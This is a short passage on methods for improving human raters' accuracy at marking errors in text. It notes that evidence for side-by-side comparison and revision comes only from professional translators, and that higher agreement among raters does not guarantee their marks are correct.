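None of the gains in accuracy comes from laypeople marking errors in prose. The first two are gains in judging who wrote a text, the critics helped experienced programmers, and the voters judged whole items. Side-by-side work and revision improved marking the most, but they have been tried only on professional translators. A developer who adopted them for crowd workers would be guessing that the gains carry over to less skilled people and that when raters agree more on their marks, the marks are also more often right.
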